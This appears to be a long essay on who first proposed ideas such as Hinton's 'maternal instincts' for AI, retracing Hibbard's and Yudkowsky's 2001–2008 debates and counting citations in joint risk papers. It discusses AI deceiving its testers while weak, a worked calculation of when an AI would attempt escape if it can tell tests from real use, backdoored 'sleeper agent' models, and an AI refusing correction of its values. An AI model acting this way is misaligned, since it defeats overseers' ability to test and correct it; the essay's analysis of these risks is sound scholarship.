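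On 20 October, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, Hinton argued that an AI that cares about people would keep that care even if it could rewrite its own code. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, summarises his comparison with a mother whose baby is crying. She may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer.

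Forum writers knew this argument well. Keeping one's preferences unchanged is one of the drives Omohundro described, and Yudkowsky used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows that he would then kill people. Hinton hopes this tendency would lead an AI that cares about people to keep caring about them. But an AI whose idea of care is slightly wrong would have the same reason to refuse a repair.

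In the press accounts of these talks, Hinton names no earlier source for any part of the proposal.

### Two proposals from 2001

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, started from the same premise as Hinton. He ruled out any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an advanced AI by force. The AI would therefore have to be benevolent by design, and most of the near-book-length report is about how to design such an AI.

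Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do the right thing even if a programmer had described it incorrectly. People who hear about an AI that destroys the solar system to solve the Riemann hypothesis can tell at once that something has gone wrong. He hoped to build an AI that fully understood whatever lets people recognize this.

He would probably have disliked the maternal part of Hinton's idea. He wrote that "Friendly" did not imply "duplicating the human friendship instincts". In his preface, he traced all the stories people tell about AIs as enemies, allies or comrades to the storytellers' own social instincts, and a story about an AI mother would fit easily among them.

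Hibbard's proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) was much closer to Hinton's. Hibbard, who worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that anyone could control intelligent machines with laws such as Isaac Asimov's. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving the machines emotions, by which he meant the values that reward or punish an agent's behaviour as it learns, and he thought their basic emotion should be unconditional love for all humans.

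Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex ones, so that human happiness rewarded the new machines and unhappiness punished them. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth.

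Hibbard saw that a machine built to maximise average happiness could have a reason to kill unhappy people. If three people score 9, 8 and 1 for happiness, the average is 6, but it rises to 8.5 if the unhappy one dies. He proposed modelling the machine's values on "the love of a mother for her children", because a mother values each child and gives her attention where it is needed. He also wanted machines to have no values in their own interest, and thought it risky to make them want human company, in case people would rather be alone.

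| | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Hibbard, 2001 | Hinton, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why control won't work | It is safest to assume that nobody can restrain the AI | Laws have loopholes | The AI will outwit its keepers |
| What the AI should be like | Benevolent, without necessarily having human instincts | Loving toward all humans | Caring, like a mother |
| How to make it so | A detailed but unfinished design for its goals | Rewards based on recognised happiness | No method yet |
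| The AI's own interests | Selfishness comes from evolution, so an AI need not have it | None | Less important to it than people's |

Hibbard uses the example of a mother to show how to divide care fairly among many people, whereas Hinton uses it to show that a weaker party can direct a stronger one. But both want a machine that puts human welfare before its own because of something like an inborn emotion, and Hibbard proposed this 24 years earlier.

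### The galaxy of tiny smiling faces

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had their first public argument over Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. In May 2003, Hibbard complained on two mailing lists that the report left crucial terms undefined, so that any rich company or government building an AI could interpret them to suit itself. He wanted governments to regulate the values of AI systems. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceded that his report was "confessedly incomplete" but was less afraid of someone choosing selfish values than of someone choosing good values and defining them wrongly.

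Three years later, Yudkowsky used Hibbard as his example of this in a draft he circulated of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The draft retold a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network classified all the researchers' photographs correctly but did no better than chance on the Army's. The researchers had photographed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky then asked whether a machine that had learned to value smiles in Hibbard's way would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligent machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

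In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected on 5 June that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's. He said that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not mistake a molecular smiley face for a person. Yudkowsky, he wrote, "should not assume such a poor implementation". Hibbard said he had improved the idea in a 2004 paper, which Yudkowsky ought to criticise instead.

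Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day, under the same heading, that the tank story illustrated a general problem with learning from examples. He argued that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can teach it at that stage that they don't count. Once it can make them, correction comes too late, because to the AI eight billion frowning people count for very little against trillions of tiny smiles. As for poor implementations, he said that by the same reasoning he could claim Friendly AI needs only a computer program and call the choice of program an implementation issue.

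Hibbard replied on 7 June that Yudkowsky had shown only particular failures and no general problem. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), a summary he put on his website, added his best-known argument, that Yudkowsky's AI had to be intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Hibbard thought this contradiction showed a "preference for drama over reason".

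An AI could know that a molecular smiley face isn't a person and still count it as a success, if training gave it values like that. An art forger, similarly, can tell a copy from an original better than most people can, and he still sells copies. Hibbard's argument establishes that the AI would be able to make the distinction, but Yudkowsky was asking whether the AI would care about it.

In *Magical Categories*, a 2008 post he later moved to LessWrong, Yudkowsky tried to explain why the AI might not care. A huge number of rules can fit the same set of labelled examples. For instance, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible black-and-white pictures of four pixels, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. If a trainer labels ten of the pictures, 2⁶ = 64 of those ways still agree with every label and differ only on the six pictures the machine hasn't seen. Yudkowsky did the calculation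 for pictures 256 pixels square, where the numbers are far too large to write out. The rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises, which the examples can't determine.

He then supposed that Hibbard had solved this problem by giving the AI exactly the human concept of a smile. The AI would behave well as long as it could produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it became powerful enough, it would wire somebody's face into a permanent smile and start making copies. In the 2004 version, people's agreement would train the AI to recognise happiness, and recognised happiness would train its behaviour. Yudkowsky thought this version failed in a similar way, and he expected the AI to mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

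The first half of this argument looks weaker than it did in 2008. Taken alone, the huge number of possible rules would suggest that no network could recognise a new photograph of a cat. Networks now do this routinely, so they often generalise in ways that match human categories fairly well. Forum readers have since argued over this point. One called the smiley faces a straw man and thought modern networks might learn a reasonable approximation of what people want, but still didn't think Hibbard's plan would work. Another replied that understanding human values does little to make an AI pursue them. The networks' success doesn't weaken the second half of Yudkowsky's argument, which already assumes that the AI has learned the concept perfectly.

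Yudkowsky credited Hibbard more fairly than his tone would suggest. He had offered to add a footnote linking to any response Hibbard wrote, and he did so in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012), a later version of the material. In the footnote he summarises Hibbard's objection, gives the address of Hibbard's reply and notes that the 2004 proposal replaces the 2001 one. But the forum writers, too, could overlook other people's work. In a commentary printed with the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although many books and articles on well-behaved machines had come out since.

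### Would the objection defeat an AI mother?

Hinton has described only the result he wants. He hasn't said that an AI should learn to care from faces or from anything else, so the smiley-face objection doesn't refute him. Hibbard had at least outlined how the machine would acquire its values, which gave Yudkowsky something specific to criticize. Yudkowsky's joke about the unspecified computer program was therefore a little unfair to Hibbard, but it fits Hinton's proposal rather well. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) makes the same point more plainly, saying that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first.

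The objection to Hibbard's use of human expressions also applies when someone tries to specify how to give an AI maternal instincts. Hinton told the audience in Tenerife that a baby's crying can determine what its mother does. An AI trained to want the crying to stop could feed the baby, but it could also sedate it.

Engineers might instead train the AI to treat crying as evidence of what the baby needs, which is more promising and close to Russell's approach. But a mother who knows what her baby needs doesn't always obey the crying. For example, she holds the baby still for its vaccinations. An AI that understood people well enough would overrule them in the same way, which is the problem of fully updated deference. Hinton's example therefore gives more support to the claim that a stronger being can care for a weaker one than to his claim that the weaker one is in control.

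Yudkowsky's warning that the AI would seem to work while it was weak also applies to Hinton's version, because nobody can yet observe how a superintelligent AI with maternal instincts behaves. A commenter under *Magical Categories* added that an AI that wanted as many smiles as possible would gain almost nothing from the few it could earn honestly while it was weak, so its main reason to behave well would be to deceive its programmers. In Tenerife, Hinton talked about a "Volkswagen effect", after the cars that behaved differently during emissions tests, and worried that AI systems might notice when somebody is testing them. The same problem would make it hard to tell whether an AI had acquired maternal instincts or was pretending.

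### LeCun's claim and other responses

The clearest claim to priority over Hinton came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* quotes a LinkedIn post in which he called Hinton's idea "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". LeCun wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over. He compared all of these to the instincts that evolution built into parents.

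LeCun had written about hard-wired drives before 2025, but he overstated the resemblance. His machines would submit to people, whereas Hinton proposed maternal instincts because he thinks submission will fail. If a general plan to hard-wire concern for humans is enough to establish priority, Hibbard's claim is about two decades older than LeCun's. Hibbard wrote in 2001 of hard-wiring "innate emotional values", and soon afterwards repeated his case against relying on laws in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*.

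Boran reports that the philosopher Paul Thagard thinks maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could only simulate it. A reliable simulation would protect people just as well, but Thagard also argues, more convincingly, that simulated care doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave once its incentives change. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher and a friend of Hinton's, preferred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Boran herself called Hinton's proposal sexist, though perhaps not intentionally, for assuming that care and self-sacrifice come naturally to women. She wanted governance and accountability instead.

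On LessWrong, a mother of two answered Hinton from experience. She wrote that maternal instinct comes and goes with exhaustion, and that some mothers disguise control as care. She thought that people were the parents in their relationship with AI and should learn how to build and repair trust. Some replies were scathing. One reader imagined Confucian scholars in another world debating how to give their AI filial piety. Another said that nobody knows how to instill maternal instincts precisely, that some slightly imperfect versions would be horrible, and that even a perfect version would leave humanity in permanent childhood. Someone else partly supported the idea because house cats have benefited from human maternal instincts.

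One commenter pointed out that mothers want to hold their babies and keep them near, whether or not the babies want it. Hibbard had warned against building that desire into a machine, but nobody in the discussion mentioned him or the smiley faces, and nobody accused Hinton of taking the idea. Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky seems to have made that complaint elsewhere.

### Holding a talk to the standard of a paper

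In his 2006 email, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had looked for a journal article to criticise because people don't expect emails written in half an hour "to be held to the same standards" as papers. (He believed that Hibbard's article came from a peer-reviewed AI journal, but it was a column in *Computer Graphics*, and Hibbard called it one in his first paragraph.) By that standard, nobody should expect Hinton to cite sources when he answers a reporter's question. Journalists also cut names that mean nothing to their readers, so he may have credited people whom the press left out.

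This excuse gets weaker with repetition. Hinton has now presented the idea in prepared talks for more than a year, at least once with slides, where he could have named a source. But he could credit Hibbard only if he knew of the earlier proposal. He could have learned of it through Bostrom, whom he had met and who co-edited a book containing Yudkowsky's chapter criticising Hibbard, but that connection doesn't show that he did. The comparison with a mother is also easy to think of. Hinton most likely rediscovered the idea independently, in which case Hibbard has priority but Hinton did not withhold credit.

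Speaking informally is a weaker defence against the charge that Hinton revived a proposal without mentioning its known objections. An audience that hears about maternal instincts would benefit from hearing that somebody proposed something similar in 2001, and that critics found it very hard to say what the machine should be trained to want. Hinton is open about having no method, but he hasn't told his listeners how long other people have been looking for one.

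## Whom the joint papers by leading scientists cite

Talks aren't expected to include citations, but Hinton, Bengio and Russell have also co-authored papers with long reference lists. Four publications from the past three years present the dangers of advanced AI to governments and the wider scientific world. Their reference lists show which earlier work the scientists chose to cite for those readers.

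In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned that companies were building AI systems that could pursue goals on their own while safety research lagged behind. The 25 authors, who include Russell, posted a first version in October 2023, and *Science* published a revised one in May 2024. In April 2024, *Science* had published *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page article by five researchers, including Bengio and Russell. In it, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that some AI systems are impossible to test safely.

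The other two appeared this year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarised the evidence on AI risks to inform governments, with guidance from over 100 experts. Bengio chaired the project, and Hinton and Russell were senior advisers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September, examined what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

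The four publications are not independent. Bengio worked on all of them, and the September paper cites both the international report and "Managing extreme AI risks", which cites "Regulating advanced artificial agents". If these researchers habitually leave out forum work, the omission will show up several times.

### Counting the forum sources

The count below includes posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, Arbital pages, MIRI reports, and books by anyone who wrote for the forums or for MIRI. It also includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because the book drew on MIRI's research. It excludes papers in journals, at conferences or on arXiv, whoever wrote them, and reports that their authors published elsewhere and then copied to a forum.

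| Publication | References | Forum posts and Arbital pages | MIRI reports | Books by forum writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Managing extreme AI risks*, authors' version | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Regulating advanced artificial agents* | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1,451 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

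"Not counted" doesn't mean zero. The total for the international report comes from BISI's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The one book is Eric Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013), which counts because Drexler later wrote on LessWrong. Chan and colleagues cite it for the possibility of manufacturing things atom by atom, which is unrelated to the arguments in dispute. Neither of the two counted lists includes anything by Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro.

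A looser rule would give a higher count. Chan and colleagues cite *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project self-published, and two other items from that organisation. They also cite a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. That report has also appeared on the Alignment Forum, and Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the September paper.

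The lists also include papers by people from the forums. Paul Christiano is an author of four of the 95 works cited in "Managing extreme AI risks". Karnofsky appears in both counted lists, each time as one of many authors of an experimental paper, though nobody in Bengio's circle has cited his argument for tool AI. The scientists evidently had no objection to citing these people, but they cited their experiments and formal papers, not their posts.

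### Control as a means to an end

"Managing extreme AI risks" contains the argument about subgoals that Bengio and Hinton had each made in 2023. The argument is known as instrumental convergence, though the paper does not use that term. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write that an autonomous system with undesirable goals could use undesirable strategies "as a means to an end". It might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, or copy itself across the world's servers so that nobody could stop it.

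Four other works are cited where a reader might expect Omohundro's 2008 paper. One is the proof by Turner and colleagues about keeping options open. Another is a study led by Ethan Perez at Anthropic, which tested language models with thousands of questions and found that larger models more often gave answers expressing a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. The third, led by Alexander Pan, tested AI agents in 134 text adventure games and found that those trained to score highly tended to behave less ethically. The fourth is "The Off-Switch Game", by Russell's group.

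A reference can credit the source of an idea or give the reader a reason to believe it. These four give better reasons than "The Basic AI Drives" could, because Omohundro had only an argument, with no theorem or experiment. Readers can still find the origin through "The Off-Switch Game", which cites both Omohundro and MIRI's report on corrigibility. In the September paper, Chan and colleagues support their warning that people could lose control of AI by citing "Managing extreme AI risks" and the international report, so a reader who starts there has to go through two more papers to reach Omohundro.

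One reference in "Managing extreme AI risks" is harder to defend. The abstract states that researchers "have warned of extreme risks from AI" and cites only the one-sentence statement that Bengio, Hinton and many others signed in May 2023. This claim is about the history of the warnings, so it was the natural place to cite an earlier one, such as *Superintelligence*, which would have added only one line.

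### Tests that an AI could see through

"Regulating advanced artificial agents" concerns AI systems that plan over long periods. Cohen and colleagues say that such a system has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the opportunity, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. They would therefore ban developers from building sufficiently capable systems of this kind. In its summary, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Russell's centre, CHAI, asks how anyone can find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the chance to do so during the test.

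Suppose a system values good behaviour at 1, a successful escape at 10 and a failed escape at 0, and knows that an escape will succeed only if it isn't being tested. If it thinks there is a 95% chance that it is in a test, trying to escape is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it behaves. If it thinks the chance is 80%, trying is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it tries. Testers whose tests are easy to recognise will therefore see only good behaviour. More realistic tests could help, but a test realistic enough to fool a very capable system may also give it a real chance to escape.

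Bostrom named this problem the *treacherous turn* in *Superintelligence*. He described an AI that cooperates while it is weak, because it expects people to shut it down otherwise, and stops cooperating once it is strong enough to win. Yudkowsky had already made part of this argument in 2006, when he warned Hibbard that a badly designed AI would seem to work while it was weak.

"Managing extreme AI risks" makes the same point, and its list shows what can take Bostrom's place. For the claim that advanced systems might behave differently under evaluation, it cites three works from 2024:

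- "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective", by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, which argues that ordinary training methods could produce such a system
- "Sleeper Agents", by Evan Hubinger and many colleagues, who deliberately trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and sabotaged code when told it was 2024, and found that standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour
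- "Regulating advanced artificial agents" itself.

Ngo and Hubinger had written a great deal about deceptive AI on the Alignment Forum. Mindermann is also an author of the *Science* paper, "Managing extreme AI risks". So the paper's claim rests partly on work by forum writers and partly on work by its own authors, and a reader would think the concern was new in 2024.

By February of this year, Bengio, Clare and colleagues could report that models were distinguishing between tests and real use more often than at the time of the previous international report, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. This supports only part of Bostrom's prediction, because a model can notice a test without planning to seize control afterwards. Still, governments deciding whether to trust a safety test will find the observation more useful than knowing who predicted it.

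### Good, Yudkowsky and the intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues trace their subject back further than the other papers do. They write in their introduction that computer scientists have "long theorized" that AI systems would design ever-better successors, citing I. J. Good's article on the first ultraintelligent machine, Turing's 1951 lecture and a 2026 article in *Science*. They cite Good again in the conclusion. (Their reference list dates Good's article to 1966, but most writers give 1965.) Toby Ord also goes back to Good in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), quoting him at length and crediting him with introducing the idea.

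Chan and colleagues are right to cite Good for the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky never claimed as his own. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a 2013 MIRI report, Yudkowsky starts from Good's thesis and asks what would have to be true for it to work. The September paper doesn't cite this report.

Yudkowsky thought the crucial quantity was the return on "cognitive reinvestment". If an AI uses its intelligence to improve its own design, it has more intelligence to use in the next round. Whether progress then explodes or fizzles out depends on how much each round yields. He showed how people could draw opposite conclusions from possible evidence such as the evolution of the human brain, the steady improvement of computer chips and the history of chess programs. As a next step, he wanted researchers to specify curves for these returns, so that they could check them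 against history and prove some wrong.

In his 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which can keep growing only if each step leads on average to more than one further step. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, the chain ends after about 1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667 improvements. At an average of 1.0006, it can keep growing.

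Chan and colleagues use an equation of the kind Yudkowsky asked for, although they took it from economics. They write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, and assume that software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software provides proportionally more research labour, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Chan and colleagues express this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* is λ/β.

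Their averages of published estimates for three areas of AI research are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Even infinitely many doublings would take only about 19 months, so the equation implies infinite progress in under two years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible and say that constraints such as the speed of hardware would prevent it.

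This threshold differs a little from Yudkowsky's, below which improvement stops. Below *r* = 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The question is the same, though, and it is still open, because the range of plausible values for *r* extends below 1 in two of the three areas. The estimates are also based on counting authors on published papers to measure research labour, and they come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may have made researchers look more productive than they were. Chan and colleagues discuss these problems at some length. Yudkowsky had spent much of his report on how hard it is to infer such returns from the historical record.

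Three works in the reference list cover the same subject as Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". The equation comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists (2020), the estimates from a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and the focus on software alone from Eth and Davidson's report. Yudkowsky contributed the question and a survey of the evidence, but none of these three elements. An economist modeling automated research could have derived the condition *r* > 1 from growth theory without having heard of him. A sentence on the history of the question should probably have mentioned him, but there is no documented evidence that the calculation drew on his work.

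### Space, review, recency and audience

According to the press release on Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, "Managing extreme AI risks" is a Policy Forum, a short type of article for which *Science* usually allows only about 15 references. "Regulating advanced artificial agents" is also a Policy Forum, and in its three pages Cohen and colleagues could easily have left out an older source that they would have been happy to cite. But the version of "Managing extreme AI risks" that its authors posted themselves has 95 references, which is enough room to cite Omohundro or Bostrom. The September paper is a preprint and has no such limit, and the international report averages more than six references a page.

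A preference for reviewed work explains the omissions even less. Chan and colleagues cite a post by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz to compare AI spending with the Manhattan Project, and they also cite many announcements from AI companies. "Managing extreme AI risks" cites the "About" pages of DeepMind and OpenAI, a GitHub blog and an article in *Time*. The omitted works include "The Basic AI Drives" and "The Superintelligent Will", which were not forum posts.

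The September paper mostly cites recent sources. Of its 92 references, 70 date from 2025 or 2026, and only three, by Turing, Good and Drexler, are older than 2017. Recent sources suit a paper about how fast AI companies are automating their own research, because figures from even a year ago are out of date. A 2013 report would have been unusual in this list, whether it came from MIRI or anyone else.

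A preference for recent work is a weaker excuse for "Managing extreme AI risks". The paper cites a 1986 chapter on voting and collective choice, a 1989 article on an internet worm, a 2002 article on the chess computer Deep Blue, and four documents from between 2004 and 2014 on how engineers manage risk in fields such as aviation and medical devices. On the danger from AI itself, it cites nothing from before 2017.

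The intended readers probably explain much of this. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the page that introduces the September paper, addresses policymakers "including heads of government". A minister's adviser who checks a reference wants to find a measurement, a law or a well-known institution, and might take the argument less seriously if it leads to a forum post from 2008. Scientists who want governments to act have a legitimate reason to choose sources with this reader in mind. But the adviser may then conclude that nobody had thought about the problem until recently, and never come across the objections that forum writers had already raised.

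Nor is Bostrom so disreputable that Bengio avoids him on principle, since Bengio's own 2025 paper on Scientist AI cites *Superintelligence*.

### What the authors knew

A missing reference doesn't prove that a paper's authors knew the missing work. "Managing extreme AI risks" does not cite Omohundro, but three of its authors, Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, knew of him, because they had cited him in "The Off-Switch Game".

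This comes closer to withheld credit than most of what Bengio and Hinton said separately, but the paper doesn't present the argument as its authors' discovery. It calls itself a "consensus paper", which readers would normally expect to report what a group of experts agrees on. Anyone accusing its authors of taking an idea would also have to explain why they cite "The Off-Switch Game" for it, since that paper names the earlier sources.

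For the September paper, there is much less evidence about "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". Davidson and Eth knew the forums, where their own report appeared, and the acknowledgments include Ryan Greenblatt, who writes on LessWrong regularly. Some of the authors had quite possibly read Yudkowsky's report. But nothing in the text depends on it, and no passage follows its wording.

When a paper has 22 or 25 authors, its reference list also doesn't show who chose the references. Hinton may have read every entry or none. A zero in the table therefore describes the paper the group agreed to publish, and it would be unfair to treat it as a personal habit of the paper's most famous author.

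Forum users don't seem to have complained about the references in any of the four publications. The first version of "Managing extreme AI risks" appeared on LessWrong under its original title, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, and the published article was shared on the Alignment Forum.

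## The reply that forum work was not published where scientists would find it

The joint papers cite papers by several forum writers, but not their posts. This partly supports the usual defence of a missing citation, that nobody can expect a scientist to find an argument in a blog post. Forum writers knew about the problem early. Between 2012 and 2023, they argued repeatedly over whether to turn their work into papers, and some warned that they would lose readers or even credit if they left it on the forums.

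### Why the early writers avoided papers

In 2012, Alyssa Vance published a LessWrong post arguing that academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI that is reliably good for people. Vance wrote that papers take months or years to come out, that people outside universities can't get most of them, and that hardly anyone reads them. She also thought academia selected for conformity, and couldn't remember a paper ever convincing her of an informal philosophical argument.

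Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), agreed that almost all discussion of Friendly AI took place on mailing lists and forums, in emails and in conversation. He wrote that he had talked with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Anna Salamon for three hours the day before, and that they had covered more than would fit in a 20-page paper because they shared so much background that nobody had written up. A scientist could not have found that discussion by searching the forums.

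But Muehlhauser still wanted the institute to publish papers. Famous scientists receive several claims to have unified quantum theory and relativity every month, and many save time by reading only what has passed peer review. He thought a busy academic would be more likely to take seriously "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", which he had co-written, than Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Writing papers also made him express himself clearly and connect his ideas to existing research. When Vance asked who had joined the field because of a paper, Muehlhauser named two people who had come to it through an article by Bostrom and said he didn't yet have permission to name others.

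One commenter added that academics would rather cite a journal article than a paper on somebody's website. Another thought that an idea had to enter academia only once and could then spread there on its own. Something like this seems to have happened to instrumental convergence, which Bengio knew from Russell. An idea that spreads this way can easily lose its attribution, which the second commenter didn't seem to mind.

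Muehlhauser acknowledged that Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known writer, found it very difficult to write with references, so his papers read like long blog posts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, cites nothing, although philosophers had discussed similar ideas for centuries. A commenter replied that a literature review would save Yudkowsky from reinventing other people's work. Critics later said much the same about Bengio's essay on AI scientists, although it had four notes.

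### Votes and comments as a filter

Five years later, the debate turned to whether a forum could filter work as journals do. Wei Dai's *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* (2017) answered academics who said that, without referees, they would be overwhelmed by cranks' work and already refuted ideas. Dai, a programmer who had made important contributions to decision theory on the forums, said he found such things easy to spot on LessWrong. He judged posts in his own specialty himself, and looked at votes and other people's comments for the rest. He pointed out that every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in the field, so only one has to notice a promising post and tell the others.

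How well this works depends on how many specialists read a post. If 20 read it and each has a 10% chance of recognising its value, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only two read it, the chance is 19%. LessWrong had plenty of readers who could judge an argument about decision theory, but probably far fewer who could judge one about training neural networks, Bengio's and Hinton's field.

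A commenter from academia disagreed that the sorting was easy. He said it took so much effort that academics had given up, and that he had given up on LessWrong too. Dai accepted that it might be too much for someone with a university job, and suggested reading only posts that have many votes or that people the reader trusts have praised.

A scientist new to the forum doesn't know whom to trust and can only go by the votes. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn’t ready for prime time* (2016) warned that without journals to choose what deserves attention, popularity and Twitter followers would decide what people read. Famous journals favour famous names, but an unknown author can still get a paper into one. The blog also mentioned an admittedly simplified experiment in which review raised the accuracy of solutions from 39% to 78%, so a reader who relies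 on votes may also be losing a check on quality.

Dai and the academic also disagreed about how visible Yudkowsky was. The academic said that Yudkowsky published basically nothing and that, for the mainstream, "his footprint does not exist". Dai replied that the people working on AI safety at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind certainly all knew about MIRI's approach, even if they preferred another. The academic answered that having heard of somebody is different from giving him academic credit, and that people earn such credit by publishing in respected journals.

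Both were probably right. By 2017, a safety researcher at Berkeley could hardly claim to be unaware of MIRI, but Jeff Kaufman was meeting machine learning researchers who had never heard of any such work.

Even forum readers could miss relevant work. Dai mentioned that Yudkowsky was by then publishing mostly on Arbital, and wondered why he didn't at least post links elsewhere. The article on fully updated deference, the best-known objection to Russell's approach, was published on Arbital.

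### What it takes to put a post on arXiv

In "Your posts should be on arXiv" (2022), Jan Brauner, a machine learning researcher, proposed putting forum posts on arXiv as a compromise that avoided the delays of journals. Google Scholar lists arXiv papers and shows their citation counts, so more people read them. Brauner added, with some hesitation, that a paper would also establish who had the idea. He worried that somebody could build a little on a forum post and then claim the whole idea, because forum posts might not count.

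Brauner's list of posts that belonged on arXiv included Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles". "Managing extreme AI risks" cites the arXiv paper on related arguments that Ngo co-wrote that year. That fits Brauner's prediction, although Mindermann co-wrote both papers and would have known about the earlier one without finding it on Google Scholar.

In the comments, a former research consultant who had summarised evidence for governments and companies said that anything missing from Google Scholar and the publication databases almost always got left out. Another commenter doubted that arXiv would help, because anyone who looked up an AI safety topic would find LessWrong and the Alignment Forum at the top of the results anyway.

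Whether a search turns up the forum work depends on the words used. Searching for "instrumental convergence" or "tool AI" leads to the forums in seconds. But Hinton talked about subgoals and Bengio about AI scientists, and searching for those terms brings up a great deal of unrelated research. A newcomer who didn't know the forum's name for an idea would have had trouble finding its discussion there.

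Submitting to arXiv was quick for people who were used to it. One mathematician with 28 papers there said he had never had a problem and usually needed less than 15 minutes. A new author might need an endorsement from someone who had published in the same subject area, although a university email address often made this unnecessary. The moderators preferred papers written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, and commenters advised authors to copy the layout of a major conference. Moderators could reject a paper without explanation. They turned down several converted blog posts, including one by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

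Dan Hendrycks, whose work on competition Bengio had cited, strongly favoured sending the forum's very best work to arXiv. But as a rule of thumb, he advised against submitting anything that had taken less than 300 hours of work. ArXiv's moderators had told some professors that papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project would probably be rejected, and Hendrycks didn't want forum writers to annoy the moderators.

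David Manheim, who had helped turn several forum projects into papers, supplied estimates of the work involved.

| Paper | Work before the conversion | Work to turn it into a paper |
|---|---|---|
| On Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it) | Well under 300 hours of writing, plus about 50 hours of discussion | About 100 hours, shared among several people |
| By Issa Rice, on why people pursue MIRI's mathematical research | Less than 20 hours of writing, by Rice's own estimate | 89 hours that Rice logged, plus 20 to 60 from Manheim |
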